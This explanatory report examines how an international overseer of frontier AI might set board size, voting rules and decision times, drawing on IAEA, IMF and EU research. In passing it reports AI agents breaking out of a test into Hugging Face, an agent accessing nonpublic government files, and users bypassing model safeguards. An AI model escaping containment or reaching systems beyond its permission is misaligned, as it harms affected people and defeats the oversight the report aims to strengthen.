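# Board size, representation and decision speed in an international body overseeing frontier AI

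## What would an international overseer of frontier AI have to decide, and how fast?

A frontier AI developer is a company or state body, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some national and regional laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, apply to these developers, but as of early December 2026 no international organisation can approve their systems, inspect their records or order them to stop work. During 2026, heads of government, scientists and people inside the companies called for an organisation that could do at least some of this. Few of them said who should sit on its board or how the board should vote.

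Other international organisations have also had to balance representation against speed. Governments are more likely to accept an outcome if every affected country has a seat, but decisions take longer when many delegations have to consult their capitals and hear each other out. A board of five or six people can meet by telephone the same evening, but most of the world has no part in its decisions. The right balance for an AI overseer depends on what it has to decide and how long each decision can wait.

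### The layers of an international organisation

Most international organisations divide their work among three or four layers. Every member has a seat in the plenary, which usually meets once a year or less often to elect the board, adopt the budget and change the basic rules. The board, sometimes called a council, governing body or management board, governs between plenary sessions. Some boards have a small executive committee that prepares decisions or takes them on the board's behalf. The secretariat, made up of the permanent staff and their head, carries out decisions and takes some itself where the rules allow.

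The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has a General Conference of all its members, a Board of Governors and a Secretariat under a Director General. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, named the IAEA as a comparison when he proposed an institution for AI, Anews reported. An "IAEA for AI" could give the power to order an inspection to any of these three organs. That choice would largely determine how fast it could order one, because a secretariat's staff work every day, while a plenary has to assemble delegations from all over the world.

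### Who asked for an overseer

A statement by AI scientists, reported by Fortune (2024), proposed national authorities to respond to AI incidents and, in the long term, a new international body. In June 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Group of Seven summit in France that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to SecurityWeek. A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories wanted the effort to be international because competition makes companies and countries unwilling to slow down alone.

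The most prominent request came on 21 September 2026, when Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement with 20 other leaders. The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance at breaking into computer systems, above which extra precautions apply.

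The call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, added Japan and India. The call therefore began without the United States and China, the two governments with legal authority over most frontier AI developers. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The call remains a political statement with no binding force, agency or thresholds of its own.

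On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a narrower request. They want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious security incidents that would eventually be made public. Containment means keeping a system under test away from anything it could damage, and the scientists want developers to begin by cutting frontier models off completely from outside networks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that they consider voluntary commitments insufficient. Six US companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House a few weeks earlier.

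The letter followed several incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. The scientists blamed weak security as well as the power of the models. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, published by Lowyat.NET, quotes them as saying that some of the incidents were "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and he goes further, arguing that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. That is an argument against fears of extinction, but it hardly counts against containment standards, which exist to prevent ordinary engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, objected more directly, telling Reuters that the AI Act is already enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

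Two meetings in November produced further appeals. In Paris, governments and companies signed a call for AI security that commits them to a common framework for evaluating models, stronger early warning of serious incidents, and ways for developers to interrupt their own systems (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026). The signatories also agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but the French group CeSIA objected that the text is too weak to be effective (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

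Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December.

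### Four kinds of decision

These appeals list functions, which translate into four kinds of decision that somebody would have to vote on or sign. The leaders' call sets no deadlines, so the time available for each kind is a rough estimate, based on how much harm could happen while the decision is pending and how much harm a hasty decision could do if it is wrong.

An overseer can take months or years to set standards, which are general rules for all developers, for example on how to isolate a model during tests or which incidents they must report. One more month of drafting seldom does much damage, whereas a bad rule binds everybody until the members change it. Guterres's year for a framework is about the right order of magnitude. Five years is too long, because the standard will describe systems that nobody uses any longer. The scientists evidently had this delay in mind when they asked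 developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on something more formal.

An international overseer could take weeks to decide whether to approve a model or a developer. The evaluators need time to run their tests, but the developer has a finished product and rivals who are not waiting. In the September call, the leaders ask for mandatory testing but do not mention an international body that could refuse permission. Some lawyers would rather not have such a power. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, whose paper is summarised in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, favours confidential notification to a regulator over licensing, with the notification followed by a risk assessment and, where the danger justifies it, restricted access.

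The 2026 incidents that Biometric Update lists all occurred during testing, before the systems reached customers. An overseer whose only check was to approve models before release would have acted too late to prevent them. It might have caught the fault if it had instead approved the developer, covering its test facilities as well as its products.

An overseer would have days to decide whether to order an inspection or access to records. When someone reports a problem, the system may still be running, logs may be due for routine deletion, and the people involved have begun to settle on a version of events. The leaders' word "verification" covers this power, if governments are willing to read it that way. The trigger could be an incident report or a message from an employee; the governments in Paris plan to open confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks.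 The decision is awkward for a board because the inspected developer's government may well have a seat on it. One existing answer is the consensus-minus-one rule, under which a single objection does not block a decision. A former chief of staff of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) writes in IPS Journal that the body behind the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention approves its country assessments this way.

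An international overseer would have only hours to decide on an emergency halt. An AI agent that has got into outside systems can move on to others before delegates can meet, and if a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) leave the developer's control, nobody can recall them. The September call is weakest here, because it would have the institution *convene* states once a model crosses a threshold, which would not in itself produce a decision. The writer in IPS Journal wants governments to add an emergency mechanism. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, supports one for her own government. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that when asked in Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models, she said yes, and that it should be a condition of sale.

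The closest thing so far to a real emergency halt came from a single government, without an international board. In June 2026, after a report that users could bypass the safeguards of two Anthropic models, the US government directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, which affected far more people than the government had targeted. Biometric Update notes that the order also raised questions about the evidence behind it and how it could be reviewed. An international overseer with the same power would need to answer those questions as well as have a fast procedure.

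### Decision time

Decision time is the time from notice of a problem to a decision that binds. It is the sum of five parts:

*T* = *n* + *c* + *d* + *v* + *o*

Here *n* is the time the secretariat takes to notify members and send them the papers, *c* is the time to convene them, *d* is the time for deliberation, *v* is the time for the vote, and *o* is any period in which members may still object before the decision takes effect. Informal talks can go on during *n* and *c*, so the terms measure calendar days rather than the amount of work.

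Suppose that a secretariat needs 3 days to circulate the papers, the rules require 14 days' notice of a meeting, the board debates for 2 days and votes at the end of the second, and members then have 30 days to object. Decision time is 3 + 14 + 2 + 0 + 30 = 49 days, which is quick for setting a standard, slow for approving a model, and far too slow for ordering an inspection or, even more urgently, a halt. Halving the debate would save only one day. If the board instead met by video with one day's notice and the objection period did not apply, decision time would fall to 6 days with the same members and just as much debate. A large board may well need longer debates, but in a case like this most of the delay comes from the rules of procedure.

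Two other delays fall outside the definition and can matter just as much. The first is between the incident and the overseer hearing of it, which the scientists' registry would help reduce. A board that can order a halt in two hours has gained little if it hears of the incident a week late. The second comes after the decision, while the developer or a national authority carries it out.

### Why representation counts

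There are three reasons not to give all four powers to the head of the secretariat, even though that would be the fastest arrangement. The first is consent. States can stay out of an international organisation or leave it, and they have little reason to accept rules from a body in which they have no voice. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives, according to Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. These states also have an alternative in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 signatory countries, as Mills (2026) reported in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. Resentment of a different sort followed the American directive of June. French president Emmanuel Macron thought it good that US officials recognised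 the danger, but called the measure "strictly nationalist".

Wide membership does not guarantee consent. Every state had a seat on the UN General Assembly committee that approved a draft resolution on AI governance on 25 November, but the vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The votes in favour made up 58 per cent of those cast for or against, and 43 per cent when abstentions are included. The European Union objected, as did the United States, whose government has authority over OpenAI and Anthropic.

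Broader representation also gives the board more information. Two countries may build most of the models, but failures occur everywhere. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed nonpublic files on his country's Medicare statistics portal. AI models also perform worse, and can be less safe, in many less widely used languages, and a UN scientific panel has recommended that countries test them in their own languages. A board without members from those countries would hear of such faults late or not at all. Some members would have a vote but very little to report, however. Gill, citing the World Bank, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

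An international organisation has no police, so in most cases a national authority would have to enforce its order to inspect or halt. This gives the developers' home governments a strong claim to a seat, but other governments also have some power because they control access to their markets. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris call before they may sell, and Mottley's condition of sale relies on the same power. Either threat would carry little weight coming from one small country, but developers would find it harder to ignore several dozen countries acting through a common board.

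It is also unclear whom governments should send to an international AI body. An article in IPS Journal attributes the success of the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from different countries meet, to its members having roughly the same mandate at home. No comparable group of officials exists for AI. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or sanction companies. A delegate without that authority can vote for a halt but then has to persuade another part of the government to enforce it.

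## Do larger boards decide more slowly?

The number of members affects decision time indirectly, through some of the terms in the formula. A larger board needs more time to hear everyone, and if decisions must be unanimous, it is more likely to include someone who disagrees. Under a majority rule, extra members add much less delay. Most statistical studies of the European Union and other international organisations find that majority voting speeds decisions up, but their findings differ on whether adding members slows them down.

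### The price of agreement

Two American economists, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, gave the standard account of this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked how many members of a group a rational person would want to have to agree before the group could act, if that person did not know in advance which side of each vote they would be on. The answer depends on two costs. External cost, *E*, is the harm a member expects from decisions that others take against their will. It falls as the required number of votes, *k*, goes up, and reaches zero at unanimity, because each member can then block anything harmful. Decision cost, *D*, is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises with *k*, and most steeply near unanimity, where every member knows that the group cannot act without them and can hold out for better terms. The best rule is the *k* that makes the total as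 small as possible:

*C*(*k*) = *E*(*k*) + *D*(*k*)

Buchanan and Tullock gave a simple majority no special status. They expected people to want a high *k* for decisions that could ruin them and a low *k* where delay does more harm than an occasional bad result.

External cost in the original theory covers only the measures that a group adopts, although blocking a measure can also do harm. If an AI agent is moving through a country's hospital systems and one distant government vetoes the order to halt it, the unanimity rule protects only the government that objected. Hosli and Plechanovová study this problem as the "status quo bias" of a voting rule, which reduces an institution's capacity to act. For an emergency halt, the harm from doing nothing should also count, and this favours a lower *k* than the original theory would.

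### Boards of nine, 35 and 85

Suppose each member of a board independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal. A board of *n* members then reaches unanimity with probability 0.95^*n*. A two-thirds majority, which takes *m* votes, is reached if at most *n* − *m* members object. Its probability is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) × 0.05^*j* × 0.95^(*n*−*j*) for *j* from zero to *n* − *m*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* objectors from *n* members.

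The table compares a board of nine with one of 35, the size of the IAEA's Board of Governors, and one of 85, roughly the size of the EU's tripartite agency boards. The fourth column repeats the two-thirds calculation for a contentious proposal, to which each member has a 40 per cent chance of objecting. The last column shows how long one round of speeches takes at three minutes a member.

| Members | Unanimity, 5% object | Two thirds, 5% object | Two thirds, 40% object | One round of speeches |
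|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63% | 99.9% (6 votes needed) | 48% | 27 minutes |
| 35 | 17% | over 99.9% (24 votes) | 20% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 85 | 1% | over 99.9% (57 votes) | 11% | 4 hours 15 minutes |

Under unanimity, a proposal that would probably pass with nine members is almost certain to fail with 85. Under the two-thirds rule, extra members slightly improve the chances of a proposal with wide support, because a few objections matter less in a bigger group. Nine members will fail to find six votes about once in 1,600 attempts, while 35 will fail to find 24 less than once in ten million. But when opinion is badly divided, with 40 per cent objecting for example, the larger board is more likely to fall short of two thirds. Division on that scale is plausible, since opposition to the UN committee's draft on AI governance in November was 42 per cent, excluding abstentions.

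Real objections are correlated, since allies tend to vote together. If the 35 members belonged to five blocs of seven, and each bloc had a 5 per cent chance of objecting as a whole, unanimity would succeed 77 per cent of the time rather than 17. The two-thirds rule would succeed slightly less often than before, at 98 per cent, because two objecting blocs could defeat a proposal.

Members can also bargain objections away, which takes time. At a 5 per cent objection rate, a board of nine has on average fewer than one objector and a board of 85 has about four. If the chair talks to objectors one at a time and needs two days to satisfy each, bargaining takes more than a week on the larger board. A concession to one member may also upset another. The voting rule affects the objection rate too, since a member that can block a decision has a reason to object even to a proposal it could accept. *Decisionmaking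 in an Enlarged European Union* describes this as taking the other members "hostage", and notes that under majority voting the others can outvote a member that tries it.

Speaking time is a smaller problem. Even with 85 members, a full round of speeches fits into an afternoon. That delay hardly matters for a standard that took a year to draft, but it could use up most of the time available for an emergency halt. Many organisations limit speaking time in their rules, and Polat's *Constitutions of international organisations* compares such rules in more than 110 of them. Polat writes that less discussion speeds up decisions but gives delegates less opportunity to exchange information and challenge one another, which may make the decisions worse and less legitimate.

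### Four jobs for one board

If speed were all that mattered, every organisation would have a small board. Martinez-Diaz (2008), in *Executive Boards in International Organizations*, explains why they do not. He wrote the paper for the evaluation office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and compared the Fund's board with those of eleven other organisations. In his account, governments expect a board to play four roles:

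- As a political counterweight, it checks the staff's decisions against the interests of member governments.
- As performance police, it judges the management against standards that the members agreed in advance.
- As a democratic forum, it lets every member speak and be heard, even where votes are unequal.
- As a strategic thinker, it works out how the organisation should adapt as the world changes.

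Martinez-Diaz argues that no single board can play all four roles well, because they require opposite features. Directors who serve short terms and are easily removed will follow their governments closely, which suits a political counterweight, but strategy calls for long terms and some independence. A counterweight also has to meet often and get into the details, while a strategic board should stay out of daily business. The small board that suits strategic discussion has too few seats for a democratic forum. Performance policing requires a clear line between what the board did and what the management did, which blurs if the board takes part in every decision. Fixed standards also leave governments less room to steer the organisation towards their own interests.

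He then measured how well each board was equipped for these roles, using indicators such as the number of seats, the length of directors' terms, the frequency of meetings and whether the chief executive also chairs the board. The twelve organisations fell into three models. In the delegate-and-control model, a fairly small board supervises the staff closely, and most members share a director. Direct representation gives all or most members their own seat on a board that meets less often. The Bank for International Settlements, where central banks cooperate, is a loose fit for this model because only its founding members have guaranteed seats. Constituency-based oversight, common in UN agencies with nearly universal membership, uses a large board that has rotating seats and meets a few times a year. The seat numbers and meeting frequencies below date from around 2006.

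| Model | Organisations | Seats | Meetings | Political counterweight | Democratic forum | Strategic thinker | Performance police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate-and-control | IMF, World Bank, four regional development banks | 12–24 | From one or two a month to three a week | Strong | Medium | Weak | Weak |
| Direct representation | European Investment Bank, OECD, Bank for International Settlements | 21–31 | 6–12 a year | Medium | Strong | Medium | Medium |
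| Constituency-based oversight | World Health Organization, UN Development Programme, Global Environment Facility | 32–36 | 2–3 a year | Weak | Strong | Weak | Medium |

No board model rates as strong in more than one role, and none rates as strong at strategy or policing performance. None of the twelve organisations had performance standards for its chief executive. Martinez-Diaz thinks direct representation works best for small groups of like-minded states, which can give every member a seat without risking paralysis. If each of the 32 states that had signed the September call on frontier AI by late November had a seat, the board would already be about as large as the OECD's.

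The ratings describe what a board's structure equips it to do. Martinez-Diaz did not measure how well the boards performed or how long they took to decide. He also picked organisations that resemble the IMF, so most of the twelve lend money, and none has the job of ordering a private company to stop work.

His figures on meetings let us estimate how long a new question waits for a regular session. The World Health Organization's board has 34 seats and meets twice a year, so the average wait is three months. The OECD's Council had 31 seats and met monthly, so the average wait was about two weeks. A difference of three seats cannot explain that gap. The OECD's members keep resident ambassadors at its headquarters, while the World Health Organization's directors have to travel. An AI overseer with a large board could shorten the wait by paying for resident delegates, though this would make it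 easier for governments to get involved in the details.

Nearly all of the World Trade Organization's councils include every member, about 150 at the time, so Martinez-Diaz left the organisation out of his comparison. He cites a 2004 report to its director-general that identified the lack of a smaller executive body as one of the main limits on its ability to decide efficiently. However, the organisation also works by consensus, so the effect of size cannot be separated from that of the voting rule here.

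### Why ten directors may be too few

For the role of strategic thinker, Martinez-Diaz relies on corporate governance experts, who recommend a board of no more than ten people, or twelve at the very most. They say that people in larger groups contribute less, leave the work to others and take longer to decide. Companies largely follow this advice. In 2006, boards averaged 10.7 directors among the large American companies in the S&P 500 and 10.8 among Britain's top 150 companies.

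A board of states differs from a company board in ways that weaken the analogy. Shareholders without a director can sell their shares, and the board's decisions bind the company even if they object, whereas a government without a seat may refuse to enforce a decision. Saz-Carranza, Federo and colleagues add in *The Boards of International Governmental Organizations* that international organisations have few "owners", who all know one another and so have less reason to hand over their powers to a board. They also note that these organisations exist to create public value, which is harder to measure than the profit shareholders can use to judge a small group of directors.

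State delegates are also less free than company directors to change their minds during a meeting, because they often have to consult their governments first. Martinez-Diaz describes how fax machines, mobile phones and e-mail let governments steer their IMF directors in real time, which left the directors with less freedom than their predecessors had in the 1940s. If the real negotiation is between governments, a small board has less of an advantage than it would in a company.

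Martinez-Diaz does not recommend cutting the IMF's board to ten or twelve seats, because smaller member countries would lose some of their voice. He adds that a board of 24 is already so far above the ideal size that one or a few more seats might reduce efficiency only slightly, with a larger gain in representation. The advice to keep a board small therefore suits an executive committee, or a group of experts who choose technical standards, better than a board on which governments expect to have their own delegates.

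### More members, smaller boards?

Saz-Carranza and colleagues found that, among organisations with members on every continent, those with more member states have smaller boards. They identified 69 such organisations, excluded 12 that had no board and another 15 that gave no budget figures, and ran regressions on the remaining 42. A theory of delegation predicted the opposite, because governments that do not trust one another will each want a seat. The researchers suggest that governments limit the board's size to make coordination easier.

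However, "smaller" here refers to the ratio of board seats to members, not the number of seats. In Martinez-Diaz's figures, the OECD had 31 seats for 30 members, a ratio of 1.03, because the European Commission also has a seat. The UN Development Programme had 36 seats for 192 members, a ratio of 0.19. By this measure the UN Development Programme's board was much smaller, although it had five more seats. Part of the result is almost built into the measure, since the ratio falls when membership grows and the board stays the same size. The finding does establish that boards do not grow in proportion to membership, so a typical member of a large organisation has a smaller chance of a seat.

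The regression also linked larger memberships to more powerful boards, measured by whether the board can dismiss the head of the secretariat. That would fit the idea that a big plenary has to delegate more. But only about 5 per cent of the boards, or two of the 42, had this power, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. Saz-Carranza and colleagues did not test whether smaller boards perform better.

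### What happened when the EU changed its rules and grew

The European Union provides the best evidence on speed, because it records when the Commission proposes a law and when the member states' ministers adopt it in the Council. The EU had nine members in 1973 and has expanded several times since, while treaties have moved more subjects from unanimity to qualified majority voting. A qualified majority now requires 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

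Most researchers in this field use survival analysis, also called event history analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the chance that a proposal still pending on a given day will pass on that day, and how that chance changes with the voting rule, the number of members or the powers of the European Parliament. It can include proposals that are still pending, which an average of completed cases leaves out. This matters because the slowest proposals are often the ones that never pass.

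*In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub, 1999) analysed 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed from 1974 to 1995. Directives are laws that set a goal and leave member states to choose the means. By the end of 1996 the Council had adopted 1,006 of them, the Commission had withdrawn 121 and 135 were still pending. The usual account was that an informal deal of 1966, the Luxembourg Compromise, gave every country a veto in practice and paralysed the Council until the Single European Act of 1987 restored and extended majority voting.

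Golub's figures do not fit that history. The median time from proposal to adoption fell from 1,177 days for directives proposed in 1974 to 236 days for those proposed in 1978. The Community had nine members throughout those years, so size cannot explain the improvement. The serious slowdown came between 1979 and 1983 and began before Greece became the tenth member in 1981. Some of the improvement may have come from politics outside the treaties. *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making* (Golub and Ovádek, 2024) describes an informal agreement to renounce the Luxembourg Compromise, reached at a summit in Paris in 1974.

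Golub also concluded that the reforms of 1987 and 1992 slowed law-making, even though they extended majority voting. The reforms had also given the European Parliament a second and in some cases a third reading of many proposals. In a later study of every Commission proposal from 1984 to 1999, König (2007) found that law-making was slowing significantly overall. Majority voting in the Council made decisions easier, while the Parliament's participation lengthened the process modestly. A reform can therefore speed up decisions in one body and still delay the outcome by adding another body that has to agree.

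In 1988 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf doubted that majority voting would make much difference in practice. Schulz and König (2000) tested his view with an econometric model of the time between a proposal and a decision. According to König (2008), their data covered 5,183 proposals from 1984 to 1995. They rejected the Cox model, the most widely used form of survival analysis, which in its standard form assumes that a factor changes the chance of adoption by the same proportion on day 10 as on day 1,000.

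Golub had also criticised an early version of their work in 1999 because it did not allow for changes in the rules while a proposal was pending. A directive proposed in 1985 under unanimity might have come under majority voting two years later, and a model that treats it as a unanimity case to the end will misestimate the effects of both rules. In *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* (2007), he called the conclusions of all four existing survival studies unreliable. He fitted a new model to his own earlier data and found that, for the most important types of legislation, majority voting and enlargement had sped up decisions, while stronger powers for the Parliament and extreme differences between governments' preferences had slowed them.

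Hertz and Leuffen (2011) argue in *Too big to run?* that each enlargement slows law-making because it makes decisions harder to organise, with more governments to consult and more positions to reconcile. They tested this with Cox models that let the conditions change over time, using data that included all directives in their period. Their reasoning is the same as Buchanan and Tullock's, and it is more plausible on its face than the idea that adding members speeds up decisions.

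The dispute is hard to settle because enlargements tend to coincide with other changes. Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, a year before the Single European Act took effect. Austria, Finland and Sweden joined in 1995, soon after the Maastricht Treaty had expanded the Parliament's role. With only a handful of enlargements to study, a statistical model can't easily separate their effects from those of the other changes. An enlargement may also prompt governments to streamline their procedures in advance, and the reform's effects would then look like effects of the new members.

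The hardest test came in 2004, when the EU grew from 15 to 25 members in a single day. *The Impact of the Eastern Enlargement on the Decision-Making Capacity* (Toshkov, 2017) found that enlargement had a rather limited effect on the number and type of EU legal acts (data from 1994 to 2014) and on the time from proposal to adoption (data from 1994 to 2012). The effect was also extremely hard to separate from those of other institutional and economic changes. Voting records and experts' estimates of governments' positions suggested that the new members may have added a new line of disagreement to the Council. Summarising the research on a London School of Economics blog, Toshkov (2017) wrote that there was no systematic evidence that the new members had slowed decisions.

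The EU may have coped with enlargement because governments changed how they worked. *The Bureaucratisation of Decision-Making in the European Union after Eastern Enlargement* (Parízek, Plechanovová and Hosli) describes how the Council's procedures shifted towards officials. If the permanent representatives of 25 countries can settle a text before the ministers meet, the number of ministers matters less. A large AI board with able staff could benefit in the same way, although negotiation among the officials would still take time.

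### Size or voting rule?

The EU provides the clearest contrast, because the same governments use different voting rules for different subjects. Most legislation needs a qualified majority, but foreign policy usually requires unanimity. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy* (2023) concludes that unanimity has obstructed EU action on sanctions, human rights, and civilian and military missions. The number of members is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The subject might explain it, because governments are more reluctant to give up control of foreign policy than of product labelling, which is why they kept unanimity for foreign policy.

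Evidence from other organisations also favours the voting rule as an explanation for decision speed. Sommerer and Tallberg's *Decision-Making in International Organizations* compared the number of policy decisions that the main bodies of 20 organisations adopted each year from 1980 to 2015. A later version of the analysis covered tens of thousands of decisions by 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. It measured growth in each organisation's output, so that those that routinely pass hundreds of acts would not dominate the results. Organisations in which states had given up more of their veto power increased their output more in the long run. Giving more authority to a secretariat, or more access to companies, experts and campaign groups, had no such effect alone. But outside access did increase output where states had given up more of their veto power, as did a stronger secretariat where outsiders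 had more access. Output is only a rough guide to speed, because a body can pass many trivial decisions quickly while delaying an important one.

On balance, the voting rule explains more of the difference in decision speed than board size does. Golub and König disagreed about methods, but both found that majority voting speeds up the Council, and the comparison of 30 organisations is consistent with this. Golub found that decisions were faster with more members, Hertz and Leuffen argue that more members slow decisions down, and Toshkov found little effect. The effect of the voting rule may not be permanent, though. In a study of 1,124 EU directives adopted from 1990 to 2019, the choice between unanimity and qualified majority no longer affected how long the process took after 2004. Governments that can outvote a colleague often prefer to keep talking, and the rule makes less difference when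 they do.

These studies measure legislation, which takes months or years, so they bear most directly on standards for AI developers. They offer no direct evidence on whether 35 governments could order an inspection in three days or a halt in three hours. To order a halt, the chair would first have to reach the delegates. If the chair has an 80 per cent chance of reaching each one within two hours, all nine members of a small board will be available 13 per cent of the time, and all 35 members of a larger one almost never. If two thirds are enough, the chair can assemble six of the nine 91 per cent of the time and 24 of the 35 about 97 per cent of the time. These figures again assume that members' availability is independent, which is not the case if delegates live in the same city and sleep at the same time.

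## How do boards of a few dozen states represent everyone and still decide?

The boards of the IAEA, the IMF and the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, each represent far more countries than they have seats. The IAEA reserves some of its 35 board seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, and its members elect the rest by region. Most of the IMF's directors speak for groups of countries and cast votes that reflect those countries' economic weight. The Green Climate Fund has 24 board members, and until 2019 any one of them could block a decision.

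### Reserved seats at the IAEA

Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board of Governors each year designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has no country among the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced country. The General Conference elects another 22 members for two-year terms, including five from Latin America and four each from Africa and Western Europe. Elected members cannot immediately stand again for the same kind of seat, so these seats rotate. The other 13 seats are reserved for the designated countries, which can keep them for as long as they remain the most advanced.

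Each governor has one vote, and reserved seats carry no veto. The Board takes most decisions by a simple majority of those present and voting, although the budget needs two thirds. If all 35 governors vote, 18 can carry a decision, so the 13 designated members need the support of at least five elected ones. The quorum is 24, and if only 24 governors attend, 13 votes are enough. Absences therefore rarely stop the Board from acting, but they reduce the number of countries supporting the outcome.

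Governments quarrelled over the reserved seats from the start. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, traces the dispute to a draft that the United States circulated in 1955, which had 16 seats, ten of them reserved for countries that contributed expertise or nuclear material. India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a "colonial situation" in the atomic age. Belgium, then one of the main producers of raw nuclear material, answered that the producers had a right to seats because there would be no agency without them. Egypt wanted any country that claimed nuclear superiority to prove it. The negotiators eventually agreed on 23 seats and eight regions, a compromise that members called a "delicate balance" for decades.

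Creating an AI board would probably reopen these arguments. The United States and China would have the strongest claim to reserved seats, and countries that make advanced chips could argue as Belgium did. Egypt's demand for proof would be harder to meet, because governments would first have to agree on how to measure a country's AI capability.

The IAEA's members have also found their formula hard to change. They enlarged the Board in 1963 and 1973, but a 1984 amendment that made room for China among the designated members took six years to enter into force. In 1999, after 22 years of talks about the elected seats, they adopted another amendment, which had not entered into force in 2026. The reserved seats are more flexible than the regional quotas, because the Board can pick different countries each year without amending the statute. That would be an advantage in AI, where the leading countries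 could be different in ten years.

### Seven weeks over North Korea

In early 1993 the IAEA's Board had to decide whether to back a demand for an inspection that North Korea had refused. North Korea had accepted IAEA safeguards the year before, which required it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors in. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), discrepancies began to emerge in July 1992. The inspectors' samples of plutonium and nuclear waste did not match North Korea's account of how it had produced them, which suggested that it had more plutonium than it admitted.

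The agency's director general, Hans Blix, tried persuasion first. In September, North Korea let two officials into a building that appeared to have a single storey. Satellite pictures later revealed a lower floor, probably for nuclear waste. Other pictures from that autumn showed a second suspected waste site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs. Blix asked for another visit because, he told the UN Security Council, an informal visit seemed "less dramatic" than a special inspection (IAEA, 1993). The agency had never before demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site. When persuasion failed, the secretariat decided to demand one formally, and did so on 9 February 1993.

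The Board found North Korea in non-compliance 51 days later:

| Dates in 1993 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9–22 February | 13 | North Korea refuses access but sends its atomic energy minister to Vienna for talks |
| 22–25 February | 3 | The Board sees the evidence in closed session and calls for access |
| 25 February–31 March | 34 | North Korea has about a month to comply, and announces that it will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
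| 31 March–1 April | 1 | The Board finds non-compliance and refers the case to the Security Council |

Very little of this delay came from the Board's procedure. Its February and end-of-March meetings took up four of the 51 days, while the deadline it chose to give North Korea took up 34. Between those meetings, the Board acted much faster. On 16 March Blix reported that North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Two days later, on 18 March, the 35-member Board met, debated and adopted a resolution, although governments had known of the withdrawal since 12 March and had had time to prepare.

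The safeguards agreement also prevented a legal dispute from adding to the delay. Normally a disagreement over access goes through consultation and, if necessary, arbitration. But once the Board decided that access was "essential and urgent", as it did on 25 February, it could demand access without waiting for that process to finish. An AI overseer would need a similar clause, or a developer could delay an inspection by disputing the grounds for it.

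The longer delay, from July to February, was also a choice. Blix had reason to be patient, since many discrepancies in such declarations turn out to be mistakes, and a country that leaves the treaty can shut the inspectors out. But the months of talks gave North Korea time to hide a site, and an AI developer could delete its logs in an afternoon. An overseer could reduce that risk by immediately ordering the developer to preserve its records, then negotiating access.

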